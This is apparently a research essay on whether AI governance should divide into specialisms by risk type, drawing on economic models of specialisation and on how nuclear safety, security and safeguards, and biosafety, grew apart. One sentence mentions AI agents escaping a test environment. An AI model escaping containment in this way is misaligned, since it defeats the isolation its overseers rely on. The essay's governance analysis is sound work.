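Many of the arguments for dividing AI governance support dividing it by sector more than by kind of risk. Someone who understands hospitals' records, staff and budgets can help with all three medical harms. An expert on accidents in every sector would have to learn about both drug doses and trading floors. Sectors also tend to have regulators with real powers. Narayanan and Kapoor note that airlines and aircraft makers have had to meet existing safety standards when they adopt AI, mainly because regulators can penalise those that don't.

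Dividing AI governance by sector would also make someone responsible for some structural risks. A health ministry already has to worry about how many doctors a country trains, and a central bank about every bank selling assets at once.

But a sector can be a crude guide to risk. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that it may be a mistake to label all AI in insurance or hiring as "high-risk", because risk may vary more between tasks within a sector than between sectors. An insurer might use AI to decide claims or merely to read scanned forms.

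General-purpose models are a bigger problem for separate fields. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that policymakers first developed many of their tools for AI that does one task, and built assumptions about such systems into them. Unlike a program that reads X-rays, which clearly belongs to medicine, a model that hospitals, banks and fraudsters all use doesn't belong to any one sector, and a flaw in it could affect all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this danger to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

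European legal scholars already face a related choice, according to De Conca. They can work horizontally, on questions of governance and principle that run across the EU's technology laws, or vertically, on how technology fits into one country's legal system. De Conca thinks doing both might resolve the tension but would be a "herculean task" for a single scholar. Mastering both general-purpose models and hospitals would probably be just as hard for one person.

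One solution would be to treat the development of general-purpose models as a sector of its own. Its specialists would study how developers test their models, whom they allow to use them, and how competition affects those decisions. They would therefore need to consider misuse, accidents and some structural risks together. The result would look like a smaller version of today's AI governance, since hospital and banking experts would handle problems such as dosing errors and bank fraud.

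## When does it pay a young field to specialise?

Even if separate fields would do some things better, it might be wise to wait before creating them. In the 2020 discussion, Anderljung thought it would be prudent to specialise more once people knew which problems were most pressing. Neither Anderljung nor the commenter explained how to recognise the right time, but economists, sociologists and philosophers have studied similar questions in other fields.

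### The cost of choosing too early

People who specialise risk training for a problem that no longer matters by the time they finish. A student who began a doctorate on one kind of AI system in 2020 might have finished after companies stopped building that kind. A field that divides takes a similar risk when it sets up degree programmes, journals and professorships, which are hard to close. A professor of AI misuse would also have a reason to keep seeking funding for misuse research, even if accidents turned out to be much more dangerous.

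Dafoe's case for a broad portfolio also rested on uncertainty, but Dafoe thought that people would still have to choose between areas. Allocating money is harder for someone who thinks every area might matter than for someone who is sure that most are worthless, because there are more areas to compare.

### Research as a product and research as training

Dafoe guessed that about 80% of the value of AI governance research lies outside its findings, based on a contrast between two models of research. In the product model, research is valuable because it answers specific questions. Work on a COVID-19 vaccine fits this model well, because nearly everyone who paid for it wanted a usable vaccine. Dafoe thought researchers help keep the product model popular, since a grant application is more convincing if it promises a concrete result.

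On the field-building model, most of the value of research comes from how it benefits the people who do it. Researchers gain expertise, credibility and contacts. Junior researchers also get training, and employers find out which of them are good. Dafoe expected findings to account for a larger share of the value in AI safety research than in AI governance research, but still less than half.

Dafoe nevertheless advised most researchers to concentrate on producing good answers. He compared this to basic science, where governments award grants on each project's merits, even though they justify the spending partly by the trained people and new businesses it produces.

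In a footnote to the essay, Dafoe wrote that the product model becomes more appropriate as particular problems become clearer and more urgent and require a written solution. His extreme case was drafting the constitution of an important new institution, and even there he expected the drafters' unwritten knowledge to be critical.

The footnote partly explains when Anderljung's "later" would be. A field needs adaptable people as long as nobody knows what a government will ask for, but once a government wants the text of a regulation by the end of the year, the field needs people who already know the regulation's subject in detail.

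### How far the argument holds in 2026

Several problems have now reached the stage Dafoe described. If the judge in California orders OpenAI to change how it tests dangerous models, someone will have to define adequate isolation. The AI Security Institute already needs virologists who can design tests. American officials have to decide whether to let competing companies agree to slow down, and any exemption or guidance will need exact wording.

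Other problems, such as AI's effect on jobs, are at an earlier stage. Dafoe's doubts about early plans for international control still apply, since the right plan would depend on which countries were ahead and what they could verify about each other.

Anderljung's test may also have been too strict. People can tell that two problems each deserve full-time specialists without knowing which problem is most pressing. Medical schools train both cancer doctors and heart doctors without first settling which disease is worse. A ranking matters most when people and money are so scarce that working on one problem means neglecting another. AI governance was closer to that position in 2020, when Dafoe described it as new and relatively neglected.

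### A two-period calculation

An example with invented numbers shows what the argument for waiting depends on. A field faces three problems, and nobody knows which is the most pressing until the second period. In each period, specialised work yields 9 if it is on the most pressing problem and 0 otherwise, while broad work always yields 4. A field that picks a specialism at random in the first period has a one-in-three chance of being right, so its expected yield in that period is 3.

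| Strategy | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay broad, then specialise | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Specialise at random, then switch for free | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Specialise at random, with no way to switch | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Stay broad throughout | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Waiting is the best strategy here, but its advantage over specialising early ranges from 1 to 7, depending on how easily people can change specialism. A virologist would find it hard to become a labour economist, while a lawyer might move easily from liability to competition law. Waiting is also best only if people learn which problem matters by the second period. Otherwise specialists would still be guessing, and the best plan would be to stay broad throughout.

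The advantage of waiting under free switching also depends on the payoffs. If specialised work on the right problem yielded 15 instead of 9, choosing a problem at random would yield 5 on average in the first period, more than broad work would. Specialising early would then yield 20 in total, and waiting would yield 19. If nobody could switch, specialising early would yield only 10.

The example assumes that the field learns the answer whether or not anyone specialises. In practice, a field may discover how serious a problem is only because some people have studied it closely. Suppose that one researcher in ten specialises early and that their work reveals the most pressing problem. The field would get 3.9 in the first period (3.6 from the broad researchers and an expected 0.3 from the specialists). If everyone could then specialise in the right problem, the total over both periods would be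 12.9, compared with 8 if the whole field had stayed broad and learned nothing. A few early specialists can therefore be worth having even when it would be a mistake for everyone to specialise that early.

Dafoe's field-building model weakens the case for waiting in another way. If 80% of the value of research lies outside its findings, a specialist who chose the wrong problem wouldn't have wasted all the effort. Then 7.2 of the 9 units would come from skills, contacts and credibility. If a third of those, or 2.4 units, were useful whichever problem mattered, the expected value of choosing a problem at random would rise from 3 to 4.6. Specialising early would then yield 13.6 units, compared with 13 for waiting, if people could switch problems without loss. If they couldn't switch at all, waiting would still be better.

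### Coordination costs

The two-period example leaves out the work of combining what specialists know. Adam Smith thought the size of the market limited how far people could specialise. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, Becker and Murphy (1992) argue that the limit is more often the cost of coordinating specialists.

In their model, making a product requires a complete range of tasks, which a team of *n* people divides equally. As the team grows, each person does a smaller share of the tasks and has more time to learn and practise each one, so output per person rises with *n*. It also rises with general knowledge, which makes time spent on training more productive.

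Larger teams have more trouble with people who shirk, threaten to withhold an essential task, or misunderstand one another. Becker and Murphy count these problems as coordination costs. Without such costs, everyone in the market would join one team and each do one tiny task. The best team size is the point where the benefit of one more specialist equals the extra coordination cost.

The same reasoning can apply to the number of specialisms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *n* specialisms bring a benefit of 10√*n* but lose 2*n* of it to coordination. One more specialism adds about 5/√*n* to the benefit and 2 to the loss. These are equal when √*n* is 2.5, so the best number is 6.25. If the loss per specialism doubles to 4, √*n* falls to 1.25 and the best number to about 1.6.

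| Specialisms | Benefit | Net benefit at a cost of 2 each | Net benefit at a cost of 4 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 10.1 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 11.3 | 5.3 |
| 6 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 31.6 | 11.6 | −8.4 |

Three specialisms are clearly better than one if coordinating them takes the lower amount of effort, but worse if it takes the higher amount. Two people could therefore agree on what specialists in misuse, accidents and structural risk would achieve, and still disagree about dividing the field because they differ on how much effort coordination would take.

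Becker and Murphy give the example of paediatricians, most of whom don't specialise in one childhood disease. They would learn more about the disease if they did, but parents often don't know what is wrong with a child and would have to visit several doctors. Specialists are more common for conditions such as liver disease and cancer, which take a lot of knowledge to detect and treat. Similarly, a hospital whose AI system has recommended a dangerous dose may not know whether someone tampered with the system, the system failed, or the supplier skipped tests to save money. The hospital would probably want to begin with someone who understood all three possibilities.

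Someone who learns two subjects can also avoid some of the problems of coordinating two specialists. Becker and Murphy note that joint degrees are more common in law and economics than in health economics, because a medical degree takes much more investment than a law degree. Combining AI governance with law would similarly be easier than combining it with virology.

Growth in knowledge, by contrast, favours more specialisation. British civil engineers founded their institution in 1818. Mechanical engineers had their own society by 1847, electrical engineers by 1871 and automobile engineers by 1906. In the nineteenth century probably no more than 15% of physicians were specialists, while Becker and Murphy put the recent American figure at over 75%. In the numerical example, new knowledge that doubled the benefit to 20√*n* would raise the best number of specialisms from 6.25 to 25 if coordination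 costs stayed the same.

The model is a less reliable guide to academic fields than to companies. Becker and Murphy assume that teams reach an efficient size, and they think competition makes this a good approximation. A company that divides its work too finely loses money. Researchers who divide a field too finely may still get their own journals and professorships, while much of the burden falls on a minister who has to reconcile their reports.

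### The burden of knowledge

As knowledge in a field grows, newcomers have more to study before they can add anything (Jones, 2009, *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*). They can study for longer or learn a narrower subject, but if they learn a narrower subject they will need help from others. The inventors Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor, for example, worked out an architecture for the microprocessor but didn't know how to turn it into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin, who did.

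Jones looked for these responses in 2.1 million American patents that were granted between 1975 and 1999 and listed their inventors. The average number of inventors per patent rose 35%, from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 areas of technology. Jones found the ages of about 56,000 inventors by matching their names and postcodes to a website of birthdays. Among those who first appeared in the data between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade.

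Jones measured specialisation by how often solo inventors switched technological area between one patent and the next. Such switches became about 6% less likely per decade. Larger teams could hide this decline, because a team can enter a new area by recruiting someone who knows it.

Jones also compared areas of technology. To estimate how much knowledge lay behind a patent, Jones counted the earlier patents it cited, the patents those had cited, and so on. In areas where this count was higher, inventors worked in bigger teams and changed area less often. Drug patents had an average of 2.91 inventors, while patents on amusement devices had 1.41. But the average age at first invention hardly varied, and was 29 in 31 of the 36 areas.

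Jones explains the uniform age with a model in which people choose careers partly by how much they expect to earn. If one area took longer to learn without paying more, people would avoid it until its rewards rose. Inventors therefore get about the same amount of education whatever area they choose, and those in deeper areas specialise more narrowly.

The inventors whose birthdays Jones could find weren't a random sample, which weakens the age data. Patents also measure invention, which is different from writing a good policy proposal. But if the pattern holds more widely, people who work on AI governance will specialise as the subject gets deeper, whatever it is called. Some already have to specialise because their work depends on older subjects. A young field may have few essential books of its own, but anyone who assesses how useful AI is to a bioterrorist has to learn virology.

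The burden can also become lighter. Jones suggests that a scientific revolution could simplify what people need to learn, and that better teaching could help them learn it faster. In AI, knowledge can go out of date, so newcomers may be able to skip much of what their predecessors studied.

### Specialists and generalists after the Soviet collapse

It is hard to tell whether specialists do better in fast-moving subjects, because good specialists may be the reason a subject moves fast. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019), in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, used the collapse of the Soviet Union to get around this problem. Soviet mathematicians had been strong in some areas, such as integral equations and Fourier analysis, but their government had restricted travel and publication abroad. Around 1990, much of their work suddenly became available. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis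 had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when a Soviet colleague told him that mathematicians there had done a lot of work on such problems.

Teodoridis and colleagues followed 6,358 mathematicians outside the Soviet Union from 1980 to 2000. Specialists were those whose papers before the Soviet collapse all fell in a single one of 33 areas of theoretical mathematics, and generalists were the 10% with the most varied work. The study compared how the two groups' output changed after the collapse, both in the areas with the greatest influx of Soviet knowledge and in the rest. It also weighted each paper by the citations it later received, as a measure of quality.

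In the slower areas, specialists' output fell by 8% relative to that of generalists, or by 22% when weighted by citations. Compared with that result, specialists in the faster areas gained 37% on generalists, or 83% when weighted. Because specialists had lost ground in the slower areas, their direct gain over generalists in the faster areas was smaller, at about 43% when weighted (0.78 × 1.83).

Generalists in the faster areas also produced 37% less weighted output than generalists in the slower ones. Teodoridis and colleagues think specialists could understand and use the new results sooner, which made them more attractive as collaborators and left fewer good opportunities for everyone else. Immigration of Soviet mathematicians doesn't seem to explain the pattern, which also appeared in Japan, where no such immigration was documented.

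This is good evidence about mathematicians, but the study would have counted someone as a generalist for dividing their papers equally between two areas of theoretical mathematics. By that standard, nearly everyone in AI governance is a generalist, including many who consider themselves specialists. The specialists who benefited also worked in a mature discipline, whose members agree on what counts as a proof and so could easily judge their results.

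### How a community should spread its people

A community can be badly organised even when each member makes a sensible choice. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They could use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that the photographs give an individual a better chance, so everyone uses them, and no one finds the structure because only the models would have worked.

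Kitcher asks how a ruler who cared only about the result would assign chemists to different methods. In one version, each method has a maximum chance of success, and each added chemist raises the method's chance towards that maximum by less than the one before. The ruler should divide the chemists if there are many of them, if the methods respond quickly to extra effort, or if the methods have similar prospects.

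For example, suppose the better method has at most a 60% chance of success and the other at most 30%, and each person added to a method closes about a tenth of the remaining gap to its maximum. With six chemists, all of them should use the better method. With 30, about 18 should use the better method and 12 the other. That split gives a 71% chance of success, compared with 57% if all 30 used the better method. Dividing people between two methods can therefore make sense in a large field even when it doesn't in a small field with the same two methods.

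In another version, a method makes little progress until enough people work on it. A researcher who leaves the popular method alone achieves almost nothing, so nobody leaves, even though everyone would benefit if several people moved together. Kitcher suggests that heads of laboratories can help by moving a whole group. In AI governance, a funder could similarly hire six people to work on a neglected problem instead of offering one fellowship.

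Kitcher also argues that less admirable motives can be useful. If chemists want a prize, some will choose the less popular method because they would have fewer competitors if it worked. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2010) likewise describes scientists as responding to grants, prizes and prestige, and dividing their work without a plan. But Kitcher acknowledges that people may not move between fields because retraining is difficult, which is also why early specialisation is risky in the two-period calculation.

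In Kitcher's examples, scientists try rival ways to reach one goal, and everyone recognises a correct answer when they see it. People in AI governance also disagree about the goals, and they may never find out whether a policy prevented a disaster. Kitcher's chemists also know roughly how promising each method is. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a summary of research by the philosopher Michael Weisberg, instead compares possible approaches to an unknown landscape that scientists have to explore. AI governance in 2020 was closer to this situation, which is another reason for some researchers to explore untried approaches.

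### Specialisation or fragmentation?

A field can divide because its members know what to do next, or because they can't agree. The sociologist Richard Whitley provided a way to tell the two cases apart in 1984, and *What characterizes LIS as a fragmenting discipline?* (Vakkari, 2024) applies it to library and information science.

Whitley described fields by two properties. Task uncertainty is high when researchers disagree about which problems are important or how to study them, or when their methods don't produce reliable results. Mutual dependence is high when researchers need their colleagues' results and good opinion to succeed. Stephan Fuchs later used these properties to explain how fields change. In Vakkari's account of Fuchs, a field with high uncertainty and low dependence tends to fragment into groups that ignore one another. If researchers agree on what to do and depend on one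 another, they compete more intensely, and some specialise in a new topic to escape the competition.

Vakkari's example of specialisation is research on how people interact with search systems. For decades, information retrieval researchers tested search methods on standard document collections and mostly left users out. Those who wanted to study users started a symposium in 2006, which led to a larger conference in 2016. One senior researcher said at that conference, "Now I have found my research home". The researchers who specialised had a new topic, but they came from a field with well-established ways of testing a system.

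Vakkari's example of fragmentation within the field is the study of how people look for information. Researchers on information literacy, the skill of finding and using information, moved away from it and developed their own concepts, journals and conferences. New journals and conferences alone therefore don't show whether a field is specialising or fragmenting.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. Vakkari expected researchers to use a smaller variety of methods in the parts of library science with low uncertainty. This was true in 2005 but not in 1985 or 2015, although other differences in method fitted the theory better.

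AI governance probably had high uncertainty and low dependence in 2020, when two well-informed people on a forum couldn't settle what the category was. If it had split into separate fields then, they might have stopped reading one another's work. Some parts are now more settled. People who test whether a model can help with a biological attack can at least compare their tests and try to reproduce the results, but people who study how AI affects the balance of power between countries have no comparable test.

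### Signs that a field is ready to divide

Each of these theories suggests something that an observer could check.

| Sign | Source of the idea | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists agree on what good work is | Whitley and Fuchs | Whether reviewers give similar scores to the same proposals |
| Specialists seldom need results from other specialisms | Becker and Murphy | How often advice on one risk has to change after an expert on another reads it |
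| Newcomers have much more to learn | Jones | Whether people who work alone change topic less often, and whether teams are growing |
| A specialism has a critical mass | Kitcher | Whether it would survive the loss of its largest funder |
| Someone needs detailed answers | Dafoe | Whether courts, regulators or companies are asking for them |
| Priorities have become stable | Anderljung | Whether experts rank the problems in much the same order each year |

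The second sign is probably the most important for AI governance, because measures against one risk can make another worse. Specialists can't judge it by themselves, since a group that never asks for outside advice will seem to need none. A funder could test it by sending a sample of finished policy proposals on accidents to experts on misuse, and counting how many the experts would change substantially. A separate field would lose little if they would change 2% of the proposals, but would be much harder to justify if they would change 40%.

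Larger teams are an ambiguous sign. They may mean that people have specialised, as in Jones's patents, but a team of a virologist, a lawyer and a machine-learning researcher also shows that the three still need one another. It would help to know whether people usually find collaborators inside their own specialism.

A topic could also pass all these tests long before related topics do, so AI governance wouldn't have to divide all at once, or into three parts. Testing models for biological risks might become a separate specialism while work on international agreements stayed broad. Subfields have already begun to form in this uneven way.

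### Where the theories disagree about AI governance

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the sources examine specialisation at different levels. Jones, and Teodoridis and colleagues, studied individuals, Becker and Murphy modelled teams, and Whitley described whole fields. A researcher could follow the evidence on individuals by specialising at once and still accept Whitley's reasons for keeping the field together. Jones's findings are even a reason for specialists to want a broad field, since people who know less outside their own subject need somewhere to find collaborators.

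Kitcher argues that uncertainty can be a reason to spread people across several approaches, while Fuchs argues that uncertainty about goals and methods makes a field fragment. The two ideas are compatible if people try different approaches but keep comparing their results, which is easier when they share conferences and reviewers.

The disagreement over speed is harder to resolve. AI is changing quickly, and the study of mathematicians suggests that specialists do best in such conditions. But rapid change also makes it more likely that today's most pressing problem will look minor in five years. In the two-period calculation, that possibility is the reason to wait before specialising.

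Whether specialising pays depends largely on whether new developments add to what specialists know or replace it. Soviet theorems added to it, because the older theorems were still true. A new AI model can make years of experience with an earlier one nearly worthless. Virology, liability law and labour economics change more slowly, so people who specialise in applying them to AI take a smaller risk than people who specialise in the faults of a particular kind of AI system. But those three subjects lie outside AI governance, and students can already learn them in established departments without the field having to divide.

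## What happened in nuclear and biological risk, where the kinds were separated?

People in nuclear energy and biology have worked separately on accidents and on deliberate harm for decades, and some have since tried to bring the work back together. Their experience offers some evidence beyond theories of specialisation, which can only suggest what would happen if AI governance divided by kind of risk.

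### Nuclear safety, security and safeguards

Nuclear specialists use three similar words, safety, security and safeguards, for different kinds of work. Safety means preventing accidents, such as a pump failure that overheats a reactor. Security means preventing theft and sabotage, for example by terrorists or a resentful employee. Safeguards are the checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, uses to verify that countries aren't diverting nuclear material from power stations to weapons. Its inspectors count the material, seal containers and install cameras.

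| Nuclear work | What it tries to prevent | Source of the harm | Closest AI category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Accidental release of radiation | Faulty equipment, natural disasters and honest errors | Accident risk |
| Security | Theft and sabotage | Criminals, terrorists and insiders | Misuse risk |
| Safeguards | Secret diversion of material to weapons | A government, perhaps helped by the plant's operator | Misuse risk, by states |
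| Deterrence and arms control | Arms races and nuclear war | Rivalry between states | Structural risk |

Nuclear safeguards address risks from two AI categories, misuse and structural risk. A government that secretly turns reactor fuel into a bomb is misusing it. The structural risk is that a country will feel it has to build a bomb because its neighbours might be building one, and countries accept inspections partly to know that their neighbours aren't.

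Mostly diplomats, military planners and scholars of international relations work on deterrence and arms races, the closest match to structural risk. Findlay (2024), in *Integrating Nuclear Security Dialogue into the Broader Non-Proliferation Regime*, writes that experts on nuclear weapons and arms control tend not to follow the details of nuclear security, and vice versa. Findlay treats the weapons experts as part of a broad non-proliferation community, which tries to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and also covers safeguards. So one of the main gaps in nuclear work is between people who focus on threats from governments and people who focus on threats from non-state actors.

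### Why the nuclear communities grew apart

The communities began at different times and under different treaties. From the nuclear industry's early days, engineers worried about accidental releases of radiation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, gave safeguards much of their present role. International work on security came later. According to the Council of the European Union's *Report of the Ad hoc Group on Nuclear Security* (2012), the IAEA issued its first recommendations on protecting nuclear material in 1972, and a convention that opened for signature in 1980 mostly covered material in international transport. Governments did not agree on an amendment covering sabotage and material used or stored within a country until 2005.

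Each community also developed its own techniques. Safeguards inspectors rely heavily on accounting. Security specialists began with what Findlay calls "guns, guards, and gates", and later turned to subtler problems, such as employees who help attackers. Safety engineers estimate how often equipment might fail and trace what each failure would lead to. They can't do the same for sabotage, because nobody knows how often terrorists will attack. *Safety, Security and Safeguards from a Regulatory Perspective* (2023), by a group of national nuclear regulators called the SMR Regulators' Forum, describes one way around this, in which analysts assume that an attack has happened and use the safety models to work out the consequences.

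If two backup pumps each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing when needed, and the failures are independent, both will fail together one time in a million. A safety engineer might reasonably ignore that possibility, but a saboteur could disable both pumps at once. Williams, Cipiti and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from Exploring Safety, Security, and Safeguards Interfaces*, warn that safety analyses leave out very unlikely events even when someone could cause them on purpose. They also warn that the passive safety systems in many new reactors, which cool the reactor without any action by an operator, may not withstand an attack.

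The separation also had more mundane causes. Large nuclear sites have many buildings, so safety, security and safeguards staff could work in different places, and regulators came to expect separate duties. *A Systems-Theoretic Framing for an Integrated Nuclear Energy Safety, Safeguards, and Security* (Williams, Cipiti and Evans, 2021) adds that research funders usually paid for one subject at a time. An organisation that sponsored safeguards research had little reason to pay for work on reactor accidents. The three researchers work at Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, and had trouble finding money to study how the subjects interact.

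Terminology is a problem too, since some languages have a single word for both safety and security. Experts also use different language, partly because of their training and professional experience, according to *Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2019) by WENRA, an association of European nuclear safety regulators.

Moving an office closer to one field can separate it from another. The IAEA's nuclear security office was originally part of its safeguards department. In 2002 the agency moved it to the safety department, where it joined colleagues working on radioactive sources such as those in hospitals. Findlay considers that part of the move helpful, but the move also cut the office off from safeguards. The IAEA has since set up formal links between safety and security, but not between security and safeguards.

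### Openness and secrecy

Safety and security specialists have good reasons to treat information differently. If a valve fails at one plant, engineers at every similar plant should hear about it. But if guards at one plant take 20 minutes to respond to an alarm, as few people as possible should know. Kim and Khripunov (2011), in *Time to Think Nuclear Safety-Security*, describe transparency as the guiding principle of safety, but confidentiality and intelligence gathering as the principles of security.

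Sometimes one document is subject to both principles. The IAEA's *The Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security Interface*, which summarises a 2018 meeting of participants from 64 countries, notes that some authorities are legally required to publish technical documents such as a plant's preliminary safety report. A safety report may describe the plant's layout in detail, which helps outside experts look for weaknesses but could also help a saboteur.

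AI developers have the same difficulty. A company that publishes a full account of how its agents escaped from a test environment helps other companies improve theirs, but may also teach hackers a useful technique. Separate communities make it easier to restrict some information to a small, vetted group, but also make it more likely that a safety engineer who could have spotted a problem will never see the relevant file.

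### The stress tests after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power and cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. In June the European Union began "stress tests" of its own nuclear plants in response.

In a newspaper article two months later, Kim and Khripunov complained that the tests left out security. They thought the disaster had shown terrorists that cutting a plant's outside power and damaging its emergency generators might cause a similar meltdown. According to them, the EU had cited confidentiality and opposition from member governments as its reasons for leaving security out. They feared that Europe would check whether its plants could survive a flood but not sabotage.

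The Council of the European Union reports that the European Commission and national safety regulators agreed in May 2011 to review safety and security on separate tracks. Governments set up the security group on 21 July, less than three weeks before the article appeared. So the EU did review security, but in a very different way from safety. The safety teams examined specific plants, while the security group discussed general methods and compiled 32 good practices.

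The safety regulators and the security group had some contact. A representative of the regulators explained their plans to the group, and the two chairs met in April 2012. But the safety results became available only on 25 April, about four weeks before the security group agreed its final report on 24 May. The group concluded that coordination had been of limited value because the two sides worked so differently. Its report also recommends that plants design and manage their safety and security measures together.

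An editorial in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International (2012) contrasted the detailed safety results, which anyone could read online, with a security report that had "lots of 'shoulds', but no 'is'". The editorial wrongly said that the safety and security projects had not liaised at all. The magazine's news coverage more accurately described them as having worked "almost entirely independently" (Nuclear Engineering International).

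Some of the vagueness was sensible, since a public ranking of Europe's worst-guarded reactors would have been dangerous. But the need for secrecy doesn't explain why nobody produced security findings about individual plants, even confidentially. A team with experts in both subjects could have visited each plant, published what it learned about floods, and given the rest to the national authorities. This was a missed opportunity, although there is no evidence that it led to an accident or an attack.

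### Findlay's argument against a full merger

Nuclear security received a lot of attention between 2010 and 2016, when national leaders held a series of summits on it. As that attention faded, some people wondered whether it would do better as part of the larger and livelier discussions on non-proliferation. Findlay, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, examined the idea in 2024.

Nuclear security and non-proliferation fit together in theory, because both aim to prevent catastrophic misuse of nuclear material, but non-proliferation is full of political conflict. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to acquire them, so many governments consider it unfair. They also argue about the Middle East and about how slowly the nuclear powers are disarming. Nuclear security is much less contentious because it targets thieves and terrorists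 instead of governments, and many diplomats regard it as a technical matter.

Findlay thinks this low profile is one of security's strengths. Before the first summit, the Obama administration chose the guests and agenda carefully to keep disarmament out. The IAEA's member states also pass a separate resolution on nuclear security every year, after painstaking negotiation over the wording. Findlay calls this resolution a firewall, because disputes over non-proliferation could otherwise derail the agency's practical work on security.

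Findlay also found more overlap than one might expect. Diplomats already discuss security at meetings on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in small countries one official often handles both subjects. That official easily sees the connections but has little time to study either subject in depth. Campaign groups keep the subjects more separate than governments do. Most groups that want to ban nuclear weapons show little interest in how countries guard nuclear material.

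When Russian soldiers seized the working Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, they endangered safety, security and safeguards at once, and the head of the IAEA produced the agency's first report on all three in a single country. The seizure might look like the best argument for merging the discussions, but Findlay sees it as an argument against doing so, because the war raised such large questions about European security and international law that they overshadowed nuclear security.

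Findlay concludes that governments should be cautious about bringing security into the more political discussions, since this could cause confusion and distract from practical improvements. Smaller steps, such as regional meetings, talks between technical experts, and side events at nuclear conferences, would carry less risk. Findlay also suggests that declining interest in security, if it is real, may be a sign of success. Many countries that once had no trained officials or experts now have them, and they are making progress, though too slowly.

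This is an informed judgement based on the record of meetings and resolutions, and Findlay does not measure whether security improved faster because it stayed separate. Findlay also acknowledges that a subject that avoids controversy can be short of money and attention. But the argument could apply to AI. Countries that disagree about who should lead in AI might still agree on how to isolate dangerous tests, as long as nobody insists on settling both questions at the same meeting. That is a reason to hold separate negotiations, though people trained in a single field could still conduct them.

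### What regulators concluded about new reactors

Changes in technology have made the old separation harder to maintain. Several companies want to build small modular reactors, which usually produce up to 300 megawatts, from factory-made sections. Some would have only a few dozen staff on site, according to Williams and colleagues, which is too few for separate safety, security and safeguards teams. Adam Smith argued that the size of the market limits how far people can specialize, and the size of a plant has a similar effect.

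The SMR Regulators' Forum agreed 28 common positions on handling safety, security and safeguards together. In its example of a design conflict, security specialists want to protect safety-critical equipment from tampering, but the protection could slow down an operator who needs to reach the equipment urgently. VCDNP's *Safety, Security, and Safeguards (3S) by Design for Small Modular Reactors* (2025) reports that a speaker at a Vienna seminar gave a similar example, locked doors that block access in an emergency.

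The SMR Regulators' Forum traces such conflicts to differences in what the specialists guard against. Safety specialists plan for hazards such as earthquakes, which don't adapt to a plant's defences, while security specialists plan for saboteurs, who might. Safeguards specialists guard against the plant's own operator and government, who are supposed to be partners in safety and security work.

Considering all three subjects early can also save money. If designers work out which equipment a saboteur would attack, they can put everything else outside the high-security area, so that fewer people need to enter it and it has fewer entrances to protect. A guard post staffed day and night needs 168 hours of work a week, or about five full-time guards once holidays and illness are included. Eliminating two posts would save about ten salaries a year for the life of the plant.

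Safer reactors might also need fewer guards. If an attack on a new reactor's cooling system would take many hours to cause serious damage, the plant could rely more on outside police. Williams and colleagues note that getting outside help to a site is hard within one hour but much more realistic within eight.

Other estimates suggest that the sums are large. At the Vienna seminar, an IAEA specialist cited industry data showing that adding safeguards equipment to existing facilities can raise costs by 15 to 30 percent. *Proceedings of the Workshop on the Integration of Safety, Security, and Safeguards* (Miller, Matrachisia and colleagues, 2024) includes slides that put security at 20 percent of an American plant's operating budget and suggest that new rules could let some reactors have few or no armed guards on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission finalised rules for new reactors in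 March 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). The commission's announcement mentions "graded security requirements" (NRC), though this phrase alone doesn't establish how many guards a plant will need.

A reactor that runs on thousands of small fuel pebbles shows why designers need specialists in safety, security and safeguards. A safety engineer has to measure how much fuel is left in each pebble to decide whether to put it back in the reactor. A security specialist also has to track every pebble, because a thief could use a single spent one to spread radiation. But a safeguards inspector might need to count only the canisters, since a bomb could require material from about 2,000 pebbles. One measuring system could serve all three, but only if its designers consult each of them before building it.

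The regulators still did not recommend a complete merger. The Forum expects full integration to be "both complex and challenging", and considers it neither realistic nor necessary to change the separate principles for assessing safety, security and safeguards. It wants developers to include security and safeguards staff in their design teams, and sees value in safety and security experts knowing something about each other's fields. Britain's nuclear regulator brought its cyber security specialists together with the engineers who assess control systems. The two groups kept their own vocabulary but found that they often used similar methods.

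Some participants at the 2018 IAEA meeting said that specialists can work in isolation even within a single regulator, so putting them in one organisation may not be enough to get them to work together. Some countries intended to keep their existing arrangements. The savings are also mostly forecasts, because very few small modular reactors are operating yet.

### Biosafety and biosecurity

Biologists make a similar distinction. Biosafety means preventing accidental infections and releases of dangerous organisms, while laboratory biosecurity means preventing people from stealing or deliberately misusing those organisms.

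Biosafety developed first, and much of its early expertise came from the American biological weapons programme, whose workers needed protection from the diseases they were studying. Safety officers from its laboratories began meeting in 1955. Genetic engineering brought in many more scientists, who agreed at a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975 that an experiment's containment should match its estimated risk. By the mid-1980s, both the World Health Organization (WHO) and the US government had published biosafety manuals.

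Police and national security officials did more to shape biosecurity. In 1995 an American with ties to white supremacist groups ordered plague bacteria by mail, and Congress passed a law the next year to control transfers of dangerous organisms. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax, which killed five people. New laws then required laboratories to register the most dangerous organisms and required the government to vet the people who handled them.

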